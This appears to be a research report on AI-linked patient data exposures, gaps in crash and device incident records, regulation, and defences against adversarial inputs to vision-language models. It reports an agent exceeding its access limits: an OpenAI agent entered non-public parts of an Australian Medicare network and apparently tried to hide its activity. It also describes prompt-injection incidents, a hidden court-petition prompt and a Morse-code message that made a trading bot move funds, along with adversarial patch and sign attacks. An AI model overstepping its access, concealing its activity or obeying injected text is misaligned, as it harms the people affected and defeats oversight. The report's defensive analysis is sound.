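In the recorded cases where AI tools exposed patient data, hospital staff had usually uploaded the records themselves to tools their employers had not approved. None of these cases required anyone to trick a model. In one case, a transcription agent joined a doctors' meeting although nobody there had invited it.

Most of these cases come from the United States, where uploading patient data can violate the health privacy law, HIPAA, regardless of intent and even if nobody misuses the data. *AI Chatbots and HIPAA*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Hart, explains that a hospital generally may not give patient data to an AI vendor without a business associate agreement, a contract that commits the vendor to safeguarding the data. Vendors typically don't offer this contract with consumer versions of their chatbots, so whether a doctor complies with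 the law can depend on which version of a model the doctor uses.

### A transcription agent in a doctors' meeting

The most detailed record is *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario to an unnamed hospital. On 23 September 2024, physicians at the hospital met online to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings, joined the call and recorded it without notice.

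The Otter account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had joined the meeting group with his personal email address, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation, so the meeting stayed in his personal calendar. When he installed Otter on his own device in September 2024, the tool found the link in his calendar and used it to join.

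The hospital found out because Otter emailed the participants a summary and access to the transcript afterwards. The transcript covered seven patients, including their names, sex, diagnoses, treatment and medical notes. Bettelheim reports that the summary went to 65 people, but the commissioner's letter gives 65 as the number on the recipient list. Of these, 53 told the hospital they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital and had not confirmed anything. The number of people who read about the patients is unknown.

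The hospital reported the breach to the commissioner on 17 December 2024, 85 days after the meeting, and wrote the same day to five of the seven patients. The other two had died. It also told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't respond. The commissioner's office recommended that the hospital contact Otter.ai directly, which it should have done at the start. When the office wrote its letter, 13 months after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that Otter.ai had deleted anything.

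The hospital has since blocked Otter.ai and similar tools on its network. The block probably wouldn't have stopped the recording, because the account holder no longer worked there and used his own device. The commissioner's office also recommended a virtual lobby, where the host must admit each participant. A lobby deals with the cause more directly, provided the host checks who is waiting.

In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, Scassa classifies Otter as agentic AI. The label fits in that nobody decided to record this particular meeting. But Otter was working as designed when it joined a meeting in the user's calendar, and it could join only because the hospital had left an old invitation open.

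### Records that staff uploaded

Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore is notifying about 3,182 patients after an employee uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI tool, according to WMAR's *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,000+ patients after data sent to AI tool* (2026). The spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment from May to September 2026. It may have contained names, dates, record and account numbers, departments, medications and provider names, according to CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach involving more than 3,100* (2026). It had no Social Security numbers or financial account details.

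The two outlets disagree about the sequence of events. WMAR reported that the employee uploaded the file during an internal review on 21 September and that the hospital discovered it the same day. According to CBS News, the internal review uncovered the upload, which could have happened earlier. Since the spreadsheet included data from September, the hospital probably discovered the upload within three weeks.

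The hospital had the employee delete the prompt, the conversation and the file from the tool's history, and asked the tool's provider to delete the data too. Infobae's *Johns Hopkins Bayview advierte a sus pacientes sobre una filtración de datos* (2026) notes that the hospital neither named the platform nor said whether it had received confirmation of the deletion. The hospital began sending letters to patients on 22 October and offered them a year of free credit monitoring, which may detect a bank account opened in a patient's name but can't show whether anyone has read the patient's medication list.

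*Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) describes a notice about a case involving radiology research that Weill Cornell Medicine in New York published on 5 November 2026. According to the notice, unnamed individuals had entered patient information into AI tools without the patients' permission and against the institution's policies. The data included medical record numbers, dates of service, diagnoses, treatment plans and accession numbers, which hospitals use to identify imaging exams. They did not include patients' names, addresses or phone numbers.

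Removing the names gave only partial protection, because anyone who can search the hospital's systems can use a record number to find the patient, though an outsider would have a harder time. Stempniak's account doesn't identify the tools, give the number of patients or mention any uploaded images. The clinical details could have come entirely from written reports, so it isn't clear that a model read any scans.

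*AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026) dates the uploads to 10–20 June, citing The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication. Weill Cornell learned of them on 6 September, at least 78 days later. It published its notice 60 days after that, the longest delay HIPAA allows for telling patients.

Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the data or viewed them without authorisation. This finding offers limited reassurance because the deletion request suggests that someone outside the institution held copies, and a hospital can't normally inspect an outside company's logs.

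An employee of the Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility in Washington State used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries. 葉 reports that the employee did this several times and uploaded patients' names, diagnoses and medications. The state notified the families of 12 patients. Similar use at Western State Hospital affected four more patients. Both facilities told the staff involved to delete their uploads before closing their accounts. These details are less certain than those of the Ontario case because 葉 was summarising another publication and mistakenly placed the state agency in Washington, D.C.

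Patient data can be exposed by accident even in approved research. Becker's Hospital Review's *Loma Linda University Health reports AI platform data exposure* says that someone at the Californian health system accidentally uploaded a file to an outside AI platform on 25 May 2026, during a study that its ethics board had approved. The file may have included record numbers, dates of birth and limited information about orthopaedic care. Loma Linda asked for the file to be deleted and announced the exposure in July.

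### An agent that went beyond its task

In mid-2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia got into non-public parts of a government network that held information on Medicare, the country's universal health programme. Bettelheim, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, adds that the agent appeared to try to hide its activity.

In this case, the agent had a legitimate research task and went beyond what anyone had authorised. Nobody at a hospital uploaded anything, and Bettelheim mentions no outsider who attacked the agent or gave it hidden instructions. The result was still an intrusion for the Australian government, regardless of what the person who set the task wanted.

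Bettelheim's account doesn't specify whether the information about the health programme was budget files or individual claims, so it is unclear how serious the intrusion was for patients. The claim about concealment needs more support than the claim about access, because investigators can see in a log which files an agent opened but have to interpret why it deleted or avoided something.

### Causes of the recorded cases

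The table sorts the cases by their main cause. The Ontario case also involved a configuration error, because the invitation still included a former employee.

| Cause | Case | People affected | Tool | How it came to light | Image or sound input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | None of these cases | – | – | – | – |
| Agent acting on its own, after a configuration error | Ontario hospital, 2024 | 7 | Otter.ai | The tool emailed a summary | Sound |
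| Agent acting on its own | Australian Medicare network, 2026 | Not stated | An OpenAI agent | Not stated | Not stated |
| Staff use | Johns Hopkins Bayview, 2026 | About 3,182 | Not stated | Internal review, by one account | None: a spreadsheet |
| Staff use | Weill Cornell Medicine, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Staff use | Lake Burien and Western State Hospital | 12 and 4 | ChatGPT | Not stated | Not stated |
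| Staff use | Loma Linda University Health, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Only the Ontario case clearly involved sound, and no case clearly involved an image. The Ontario recording caused harm because the tool transcribed the discussion correctly and sent it to the wrong people, so a more accurate or more robust model would have leaked the same information.

None of these cases involved an adversarial image or an injected instruction that exposed patient data. Bettelheim reports that experts think an outsider could inject prompts into a hospital's agent and make it look up sensitive information, but gives no example. These few cases can't rule out that such an attack has happened, especially since several notices don't identify the tool.

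### Leaks that never become public

A hospital's notice is good evidence that an exposure happened, because hospitals have little reason to invent one. It is much weaker evidence of how often exposures happen, because hospitals can only report the exposures they detect.

The Ontario hospital learned of the recording largely by chance, and might never have found out if Otter had sent its summary only to the account holder. In Washington State, the employee at Lake Burien uploaded records more than once before the facility put a stop to it.

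Some health systems try to block uploads of patient data to chatbots. USA Health, in Alabama, tells its staff that it blocks information that looks like patient data from reaching ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on hospital-owned machines. The block does not cover personal phones, so a doctor who used one to photograph a screen and send the picture to a chatbot would bypass it, and the hospital would have no record of the upload.

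Hospitals can also fail to detect access to their own systems. PYMNTS's *Epic's AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access* describes flaws in certain configurations of MyChart, a patient portal made by the records company Epic. The flaws could have let someone view patient records without leaving an entry in the audit trail. Epic found them by testing its software with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. PYMNTS reports no incident in which anyone exploited the flaws, but an investigator who relied on the audit trail alone couldn't rule one out.

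Legal thresholds keep other cases out of public view. The US health department publishes a list of breaches that affect at least 500 people. Hospitals must still tell patients about smaller breaches, but they report these to the department only once a year, and they don't appear on the list. The Washington State case, with 16 patients, is far below the threshold. A hospital can also decide that it doesn't have to notify anyone if its risk assessment finds a low probability that the data were compromised.

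These gaps limit what the absence of known attacks can prove. Suppose hospitals detected, correctly identified and publicly reported one injection attack in ten. If ten attacks had taken place, the chance that none would be public is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. With 50 attacks, it would be 0.5%. The true reporting rate is unknown. At the assumed rate, the lack of public reports would be a reason to doubt that such attacks are common, but almost no reason to doubt that a few have occurred.

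Hospitals might also record an attack under another cause. If an injected instruction made an assistant send out a patient's file, the hospital might see only that the assistant had sent it, and report a malfunction or an employee's carelessness. To find the injection, investigators would need the emails, documents and images that the model had processed, and the hospital or vendor might not have kept them.

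### Surveys of unapproved use

Surveys can reveal behaviour that never leads to a notice, although the companies that pay for them often sell products meant to address it. In the survey for the security company Imprivata, 72% of the 250 officials said that AI tools or agents were in use without the IT department's formal approval. Sean Kelly, an Imprivata executive and emergency physician, told Bettelheim that health systems should consider giving agents credentials that cover one task for a limited time.

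If the 250 officials were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, too small to change the overall conclusion. A bigger problem is that the 72% is the share of officials who know of unapproved use, so a single forgotten transcription app may count as much as hundreds of employees pasting in records every day.

A simple calculation shows how little use could produce such a figure. If each of a hospital's n employees has the same independent chance q of using an unapproved tool, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

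P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 1,000 employees, this reaches 72% when q is 0.13%, or about one employee in 800. Real use is probably much more common than that, and officials don't hear of every case. But the survey result alone doesn't show whether use is widespread or rare.

Staff surveys are more useful here. According to 葉, The HIPAA Journal reported that 40% of hospital employees had noticed colleagues using unauthorised AI tools and 20% admitted using such tools. 葉 doesn't report who conducted the survey or how many people answered, so these figures also need caution. The 20% could be too low, since employees may not want to admit breaking the rules. The 40% doesn't measure how many employees use the tools, because many people may have noticed the same colleague.

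Help Net Security's *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (2026) covers a survey by Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare organisations and so also has a commercial interest in the subject. Seven in ten of the healthcare leaders surveyed had found a tool handling patient data that staff had built with an AI coding assistant without IT or security knowing. This is close to Imprivata's 72%, but Paubox asked about scripts and other software that employees had made with AI, while Imprivata asked about AI tools and agents in general.

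Nearly nine in ten of the leaders in the Paubox survey also said that security or compliance staff always or usually reviewed AI-written code before it handled patient data. Both answers can be true, because reviewers see only the code that someone submits. Review also comes too late to protect any real records that an employee gave the assistant while building the tool. In the survey, 93% of respondents said employees gave it real records at least some of the time, and seven in ten said they did so frequently or usually.

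Training had not prevented it, although the share of leaders who had trained at least some staff in safe use was also 93%. Only half had a written policy on coding assistants in effect. Paubox recommends requiring synthetic data for test work and enforcing the rule in the tools. This could keep patient records out of the assistant even when an employee forgets the training, but it can't cover tools the hospital doesn't know about.

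About half of the leaders said that AI-generated code had contributed to the exposure of patient data or to insecure storage. The answer does not distinguish between the two, although insecure storage is only a vulnerability until someone opens the data without permission. If even a small share of these reports involved actual exposures, those exposures would far outnumber the public cases attributed to an AI coding tool. The surveys' published figures also do not separate text from images or sound, so they cannot be used to estimate how often staff upload a scan, a photograph of a patient or a recorded consultation.

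## What crash, device and security reports show about physical harm

An attack that injured someone might appear in the US road-safety regulator's crash reports, the FDA's medical device reports, or the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press accounts. None of the cases described here involves an injury, crash or treatment error traced to an adversarial input to a multimodal model. But these records show what happened better than why it happened, so they could include an attack recorded as something else.

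### Crash reports for automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all of the driving under at least some conditions. A Level 2 system only assists a driver who keeps supervising. Companies must report a crash if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had one of these results:

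| Deadline | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person struck, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except for towing |
| 15th of the following month | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, and some with less damage | No report |

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) starts a company's reporting deadline when the company receives a complaint, a lawsuit or even a press report that alleges a reportable crash. The company can't wait until it has confirmed the facts, and if it fails to report, it can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

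These rules work best for robotaxis, which usually record a crash in detail and send the data to their operator. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some record little data about a crash and transmit even less of it. The manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and may never learn that the driver-assistance system was on.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates how many crash reports companies will file under the agency's reporting order, but doesn't identify individual crashes. NHTSA expects the 106 companies covered by the order to report about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems. It calls the Level 2 figure a high-end estimate.

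Analysts have examined far fewer crashes. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, and Espeland (2026) both presented an NHTSA analysis of 1,493 separate crashes that occurred with automated driving engaged between July 2021 and June 2025. That is about 370 a year, one fifteenth of what the agency now expects. Larger robotaxi fleets may account for much of the difference. Companies don't have to report how far their cars drive, so none of these totals gives a crash rate.

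### What the crash form would reveal

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields of the form that companies used until June 2025. Companies described the scene by choosing from lists of road types, surfaces, lighting and weather, and stated what the car hit. None of these lists has an entry for a planted sign, a projected image or any other interference. The closest entry covers lane markings that are missing, worn or "otherwise altered", which could mean vandalism or ordinary wear.

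A company that suspected an attack could describe it in the free-text narrative, but it may ask NHTSA to keep the narrative and the version of the driving system confidential. Outside researchers would most need those two fields to learn of the attack and identify the system that failed.

The order also defines a crash as a physical impact, so if a poster makes a robotaxi stop abruptly and nobody hits anything, the operator has nothing to report. If the stop causes two other cars to collide, the operator has to report it, because the order includes crashes to which its car contributed. NHTSA would then learn about the collision, but not necessarily what caused it. The analysis of the 1,493 crashes has the same limit, because it sorted them by how the car was moving and by the type of crash. Those categories would not distinguish a car that stopped for a false sign from one that stopped for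 a plastic bag.

The order covers only public roads in the United States. The production cars described earlier as running vision-language-action models, XPENG's and Volkswagen's ID.UNYX 08, are on sale in China, so a crash there would not be reported to NHTSA. IIHS (2026), an insurer-funded road-safety institute, calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind.

### Reports on medical devices

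Device manufacturers must report to the FDA deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could cause or contribute to such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have narrower reporting duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. A report describes the event and the device, but it would mention an altered scan only if somebody had already noticed the alteration.

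A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 of these reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, which then had 1,357 entries. At least 115 of the reports, about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest could concern other faults, such as a broken cable or a bad battery, so the total is a poor measure of harm from AI. Reuters describes no case in which anyone suspected an attack.

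The most serious cases involve the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By November 2025 it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least 10 people had been injured. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to an artery and have sued, claiming that the AI contributed.

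Reports rose from 8 to 100, but Reuters doesn't say how many operations used the device in each period, and wider use would produce more reports even if the device were just as safe. The owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries. The courts have not yet ruled. The patients claim that the product was faulty, not that somebody attacked it, so even a ruling in their favor would not be evidence of an attack.

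Other reports are complaints, which do not by themselves establish that a device failed. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed one event. It attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed. The company has an interest in that conclusion and declined to explain every case fully, and outsiders cannot easily check it. A June 2025 report said that Sonio Detect, software for prenatal ultrasound, was labelling fetal structures as the wrong body parts. The report mentions no patient harm, and the software's owner, Samsung Medison, says it indicates no safety problem.

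Recalls are somewhat firmer evidence, because a company has to accept that its product needs correcting. Reuters cites a study by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. These figures suggest that some AI devices reach hospitals with faults that more testing would have found, but they do not show whether anyone has exploited those faults.

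### The AI Incident Database

Reporting to the AI Incident Database is voluntary. Its founders modelled it on public records of air and road accidents. Its editors collect press reports and accept submissions, then give each event a number. Entries have no fixed form, so they can record an attack, and their titles often state the suspected cause. The database leaves out events that no journalist or member of the public has noticed.

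Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026 and classes 18 of them as involving robots, vehicles or other physical systems. Atherton's (2026) list for February to April has 109 incidents, 7 of them involving physical systems. Atherton reports 108 additions in the three months before that.

The titles of the 16 physical incidents numbered 1528 to 1583 mention no manipulated image, sign or recording. Nine of the incidents involve robotaxis, which hit pedestrians, blocked an ambulance, or drove onto tram tracks and a flooded road. The six physical incidents that Atherton summarises from the earlier batch also include no attack on a model's input. Among them are a bus that a navigation system sent towards a low bridge and a delivery robot stuck on a railway line. A title can omit a cause that investigators found later, so checking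 only titles would miss an attack described only in the full record.

The totals also poorly reflect how common each kind of harm is. Atherton explains that the latest batch contains many incidents from Kosovo because one research effort searched past local news there. Some of the events are years old, such as an earthquake alert that failed in 2023. A similar search for attacks on cameras might find cases that nobody has yet submitted.

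### The nearest real cases

Two incidents in the database do involve hidden or disguised instructions. In May 2026, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained a hidden prompt injection intended to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. In the same month, a user of the social network X reportedly sent a message in Morse code that led a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. Neither incident physically hurt anyone, but they show that people outside laboratories already use such methods and that the database will list such cases when they become known.

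The closest case on the road happened in San Francisco in 2023, when the activist group Safe Street Rebel found that it could immobilise a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. The interference was deliberate and worked through the car's sensors. But stopping with an object on the bonnet is arguably the right response, and the method didn't depend on a language model misreading anything.

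The table compares these cases with several others. A case would need "yes" in all of the last three columns to count as confirmed physical harm of the kind sought here.

| Case | What reportedly happened | Deliberate attack on the input? | Multimodal language model? | Physical harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruDi, 2021–2025 | Surgeons received wrong instrument positions | No sign of one | No: machine learning that maps anatomy | Yes, but the cause is disputed |
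| Sonio Detect, 2025 | Software mislabelled fetal structures | No sign of one | Not stated | None reported |
| Sepsis alert, 2026 | An alert prompted unsuitable fluids for a dialysis patient | No sign of one | Not stated | A clinician prevented it |
| Serve delivery robot, 2026 | The robot failed to detect glass and hit a bus shelter | No sign of one | Not stated | Collision |
| US Navy vessel, 2025 | An unmanned vessel capsized a support boat | No: an inadvertent command | Not stated | A boat capsized |
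| Traffic cones, 2023 | Activists immobilised robotaxis | Yes, with an object | Not known | None from the method itself |
| Court petition, 2026 | Hidden text tried to steer a court's AI system | Yes | Not stated | No |
| Trading bot, 2026 | A Morse-code message triggered a transfer | Yes | The attack used text | No |

The sepsis alert counts as an incident here because a clinician narrowly averted harm to the patient. The delivery robot crashed because it overlooked an obstacle, which is also what an attacker might try to make a robot do. Someone who examined only the damaged bus shelter could not tell whether the crash came from an attack or from the robot's poor detection of glass.

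### How little an empty record proves

The reasoning about unreported privacy attacks applies to physical harm too. If n attacks have taken place, and somebody recognises and publicly records each one with the same independent chance r, the chance that the record is still empty is:

P(empty record) = (1 − r)ⁿ

With ten attacks and an r of 5%, the chance of an empty record is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It falls below 5% only at 59 attacks or more.

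Several ordinary obstacles are enough to produce a recording rate of 5%. Suppose half of the attacks cause a crash or injury serious enough to report, and somebody suspects interference in a fifth of those. If the image or video survives in 70% of the suspicious cases, and the public account mentions the attack in 70% of those, the recording rate is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.9%. These numbers are invented, and the true ones are unknown. In this example, suspecting interference is the step that matters most because it has the lowest rate. If investigators kept every input and suspected interference in 60% of cases instead of 20%, r would be 21%, and the chance of missing all ten attacks would fall from 60% to about 9%.

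By the same calculation, if someone initially thinks ten attacks and no attacks are equally likely, an empty record should lower their estimate of the probability of ten attacks only from 50% to about 37%.

Real attacks would not be independent, which could raise or lower the result. Once an operator recognised one malicious poster, it would probably search its recordings for others, so a second would be easier to find. But if hospitals routinely discard the exact image that a model received, they could miss every attack on those images.

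### The case that attacks are rare

A simpler explanation for the empty record is that hardly anyone has tried to cause harm this way. Somebody who wants to injure a driver can drop a brick from a bridge, which works on any car and requires no knowledge of its software. An intruder who has reached a hospital's systems can encrypt them and demand a ransom, as attackers did to the Irish health service in 2021. The intruder gains nothing by changing one patient's scan without a particular reason to harm that patient or obtain a false report.

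The database gives this reading some support. Scams, impersonation and fraud form the largest group in the May to July batch, with 27 incidents, and the Morse-code message also ended in a transfer of money. Criminals evidently use and attack AI when they can make money from it. Atherton's warning about clusters applies here too, because fraud victims complain to the police and the press, while a manipulated scan may go unnoticed.

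Money isn't the only motive, however. The activists with the cones wanted to protest against robotaxis, and a government or a stalker might want to harm one person. The cones also partly support the sceptical view, because the activists used something they could pick up in the street and didn't need a computed patch or a carefully worded sign to stop a robotaxi.

Both explanations are probably partly true. Attempts to cause physical harm through a model's input seem to have been rare so far, mainly because other ways of causing harm are so easy and few vehicles or devices give these models much control. This judgement rests mostly on attackers' motives and opportunities; the absence of recorded cases adds only a little support. It could quickly become outdated if hospitals and carmakers rely more on such models, because the attacks already require few resources.

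### What makers have to test

Because incident records give little warning, much depends on what manufacturers must test before they sell a product. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing the attacks in the laboratory studies. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, with measures "where appropriate" against poisoned training data and "adversarial examples". It doesn't specify which images a manufacturer must test, how much to alter them or what failure rate is acceptable.

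The Act treats medical devices and vehicles differently. In the version adopted in 2024, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside assessor, and Article 15 then applies directly. This was due to take effect for such devices in August 2027, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed it.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. They fall under the EU's separate vehicle approval system, and the Act requires the European Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes new rules under that system. A carmaker whose camera model misreads posters therefore has no duty under Article 15 itself to test for the problem.

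The main security rule for cars is UN Regulation 155, which the EU and a number of other countries apply. It requires a manufacturer to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, and test whether its protections work before the type is approved. The regulation's list of threats concentrates on servers, communications, software updates, and the data and code inside the vehicle. An attacker can put up a misleading poster without tampering with any of these. A manufacturer could include misleading signs in its risk assessment, and an approval authority could ask about them, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a test for them. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, and manufacturers there certify their own cars.

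Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of connected medical devices to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, show that they design and maintain the device securely, and list its software components. That list could help a hospital discover that a product contains a component with a known weakness. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA named data poisoning and model evasion (adversarial inputs) among the threats to AI devices. Such guidance is a recommendation, so a company can choose another way to show that its device is secure.

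| Rule | Products | Mentions adversarial inputs? | Prescribes tests with adversarial images or signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI, including many medical devices; not directly cars | Yes | No |
| US device cybersecurity law | Connected medical devices | Not by name; FDA draft guidance does | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars and other road vehicles | Not by name | No |

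None of the three therefore requires a manufacturer to test its model on an altered scan or a misleading road sign. Broad wording helps because attacks change faster than laws, and a fixed set of test images would soon be out of date. But it also lets the company that wants to sell the product choose the tests, so the outcome depends on how much the regulator's reviewers demand.

The FDA has fewer AI scientists to test medical devices than it did in early 2025. One former employee told Reuters that these scientists used to try to "break" the models in devices under review by testing them in many clinical situations. They were looking for ordinary failures, but the same skills would help find failures that an attacker could cause. The unit had about 40 AI scientists in early 2025, and about 15 of them were laid off or chose to leave. Two former employees said that some reviewers' workloads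 have since nearly doubled. A spokesperson for the health department said that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting AI specialists.

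## Tests of defences and of human checking

A manufacturer can clean an image before the model reads it, train the model to resist attacks, limit what its output can do, or rely on a person to catch its mistakes. Researchers have studied all of these defences, but less often than attacks. Of the 88 works that Jain and colleagues analysed, 23 concern defences.

### Cleaning the image

Covering all text stopped every note from working in the robot-arm test, but a car has to read road signs. Its software could accept text only on objects that look like official signs, and check speed limits against a map. That would exclude a message on a bus shelter, but an attacker could print a fake official sign, and a map may not show a limit that road workers put up that morning. None of the studies described here tested such a filter.

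A system can compress or smooth an image to try to destroy an attacker's pixel changes while keeping the content. In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with several older ones on Dolphins, the driving VLM from the patch tests, using driving videos altered at four strengths. The score averages accuracy, similarity to a reference answer and a rating by a GPT model.

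| Defence | Unaltered videos | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.03 | 40.86 |
| JPEG compression | 43.20 | 39.25 |
| Total variation smoothing | 38.15 | 34.20 |
| Median smoothing | 45.25 | 40.05 |
| Fewer colour levels | 45.10 | 40.60 |
| Noise removal by a neural network | 45.55 | 40.75 |
| Correction of extreme outputs | 45.05 | 40.45 |
| NutVLM | 46.83 | 41.74 |

Under the strongest attack, all six older methods did worse than no defence. Total variation smoothing lowered the score on unaltered videos by 6.9 points, while the attack reduced an undefended model's score by only 4.2 points.

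NutVLM first rebuilds the image block by block and measures where the rebuilt version differs from the original. A concentrated difference suggests a patch, which NutVLM covers with grey. If the difference is spread over the whole image, NutVLM uses a second image-text model to help compute a few extra words for the prompt, meant to direct the driving model's attention back to the scene.

NutVLM helped only slightly against whole-image changes. It recovered 0.88 of the 4.17 points lost to the strongest attack, and its largest gain, 1.80 points, came on unaltered videos. It may therefore improve the model's answers slightly in general without doing much to stop the attack.

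The extra words may not help either. Peng and colleagues report an average score of 44.99 with the extra words and 44.80 with simple grey masking. But the 44.99 average uses a score of 46.83 for the weakest attack, whereas their main results give 45.71. With the lower figure, the average is 44.77, slightly below that of masking.

Masking worked better against patches on traffic signs. The strongest patches lowered the undefended model's rating from 55.57 to 50.86, and NutVLM raised it to 53.64, recovering more than half the loss. The paper's headline improvement of 4.89% appears to be the sum of the average gains against whole-image changes (1.06 points) and patches (3.83 points). These come from separate tests with different scores, so adding them overstates the benefit.

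NutVLM also made some answers worse. Under the strongest whole-image attack, it lowered scores on questions about traffic lights from 59.03 to 54.77 and scores for detailed scene descriptions from 36.44 to 28.96. Its detector sorted 72% of driving images correctly. The whole system processed 0.44 frames a second, or one every 2.3 seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels 19 metres in that time. Leaving out the prompt correction raised the speed only to 0.46 frames a second, so most of the delay comes from the rest of the system.

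### Training the model to resist

In adversarial training, the developer computes a harmful change to an image at each training step, then trains the model to answer correctly despite it. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) did this in *SafeMed-R1* with a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, and nearly 89,000 medical image-question pairs covering eight types of imaging. They then attacked the images with projected gradient descent.

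| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| General model, no added medical training | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Medical training, direct answers | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Medical training, written reasoning | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Medical training on attacked images, direct answers | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| Medical training on attacked images, written reasoning | 91.5% | 84.5% |

Adversarial training reduced performance on clean images by less than three percentage points and improved it under attack by more than 56. This is a good trade-off for a hospital that expects altered files.

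The second row shows the risk of choosing a model by its benchmark score. Ordinary medical training made the model much more accurate but left it far easier to mislead than the general version. The general model's scores for each type of imaging are all whole percentages, which suggests that it was tested on fewer images, but a smaller test could not explain a 33-point gap under attack.

Pramana and colleagues also conclude that written reasoning makes a model more robust, but their evidence is mixed. Reasoning added about two points after adversarial training but took away about one after ordinary training. A bigger limitation is that they trained and tested against the same kind of attack. They acknowledge that they didn't thoroughly test other kinds, including attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

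Retraining a whole VLM is expensive, so a developer may prefer to harden only the image encoder. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) took the encoder used by LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and many other VLMs and trained it to resist altered images. Developers can swap in the new encoder without changing the rest of the VLM, so one repair could reach many models that share the old encoder's weaknesses.

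The robust encoder from Schlarmann and colleagues has no formal guarantee, and its success depends on the attacks and the size of the changes in the test. Their claim that manipulated images from a third party can no longer stealthily attack users is therefore too broad. Zhao and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 in their attack on commercial models, whereas a related encoder in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) was trained on changes of up to 4. That paper also notes that such training often risks making the model worse on clean images.

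A hardened encoder does not protect against malicious instructions on a legible sign, because the model is supposed to read the sign. To counter such instructions, developers train models to rank instructions by source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above text from web pages or tools. The model resisted more attacks, including kinds absent from its training, but also refused some harmless requests.

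The test used text. The ranking is easy to apply to images in a hospital, because a model should never follow instructions that appear in a scan. It is harder to apply in a self-driving car, because genuine road signs would have the same low rank as an attacker's.

### What a proof can guarantee

The training methods above reduce the success of known attacks. Randomised smoothing can rule out every attack up to a certain size, including ones nobody has invented. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer.

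A small change to the original image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the share of votes for each answer can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning answer stays the same for any change smaller than:

R = (s/2) × (z(pA) − z(pB))

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The winning answer's share of the votes is pA, the runner-up's is pB, and z is the inverse normal function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With s = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

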